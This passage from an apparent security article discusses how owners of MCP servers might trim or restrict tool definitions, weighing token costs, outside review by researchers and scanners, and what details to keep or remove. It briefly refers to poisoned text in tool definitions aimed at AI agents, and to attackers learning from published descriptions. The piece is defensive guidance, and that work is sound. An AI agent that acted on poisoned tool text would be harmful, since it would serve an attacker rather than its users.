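The server should enforce the same rule in its code. Otherwise the description, like the warning in Akamai's example, may show an attacker what to try. If the server enforces the rule, publishing it reveals little an attacker could use.

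Descriptions with security guidance averaged 264 tokens in the 1,856 definitions, compared with 15 for the basic ones. At 264 tokens each, descriptions for the 58 tools in Anthropic's example would take up about 15,000 tokens. With on-demand search, the model might load only five of them, or about 1,300 tokens. Showing the model fewer tools at a time can therefore make room for better descriptions of each.

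### What outside reviewers lose

Researchers and security scanners use the same lists as attackers. The census of 12,230 tools depended on published definitions, as did the work on SpellSmith. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) checked the published descriptions of 10,831 servers for flaws. If owners showed their lists only to customers, studies on this scale would become much harder.

The loss would be smallest for open-source servers, because reviewers can download and run them. It would be greater for servers that companies run remotely with private code. Hasan and colleagues requested definitions from running servers instead of extracting them from source code, so they could include closed products such as PayPal's server. Without access to the tool list, an outside reviewer of such a product may have little to examine.

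Users would keep some protection, because their clients still receive the tool definitions and can scan them for poisoned text. But each client receives only the definitions its user is allowed to see, and few users can compare thousands of servers. An owner who restricts the list can let reviewers inspect the administrative tools through an account that cannot call them.

Trimming individual descriptions can also mislead reviewers. SpellSmith infers risks from the published text, so a vague description could make a dangerous tool look harmless even though its code hasn't changed. Owners should still state accurately what a tool does, including whether it deletes or sends anything.

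### What to keep and what to remove

The contents of a definition can be sorted by who needs them:

| Content | Helps the model? | Protects the system? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and when to use the tool | Yes | Sometimes, by preventing wrong calls | Keep |
| Names and formats of inputs | Yes | Sometimes, by preventing malformed calls | Keep |
| Limits and rules for safe use | Yes | Yes | Keep, and enforce them in code |
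| Likely flaws and risky inputs | Sometimes | Yes, if the model reads them | Add on the agent's side |
| Inputs that this caller may not use | No | No | Move to a separate tool and check permission |
| Real example values | Only as a guide to format | No | Replace with invented values |
| Internal host names | Rarely | No | Remove |
| Software version numbers | Rarely | No | Remove unless they affect how to write the call |

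Removing details that are useful only to an attacker should not make the agent perform worse. An internal host name doesn't help the model if the server chooses the host itself, and an invented card number shows the format as well as a real one. Hasan and colleagues identified the parts of a good description, and none of those parts requires host names or version numbers. They did not test removing these details, but a model doesn't need information that affects neither its choice of tool nor the inputs it gives the tool.

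Some technical details do affect the inputs. In the MCP specification's sample tool for running SQL queries, for example, the model can use the name of the database product to choose which version of SQL to write. If the owner removed the name, more queries might fail. The owner could instead offer narrower tools that build the queries in the server's code. The model then wouldn't need the name, and the descriptions wouldn't have to reveal it to strangers.
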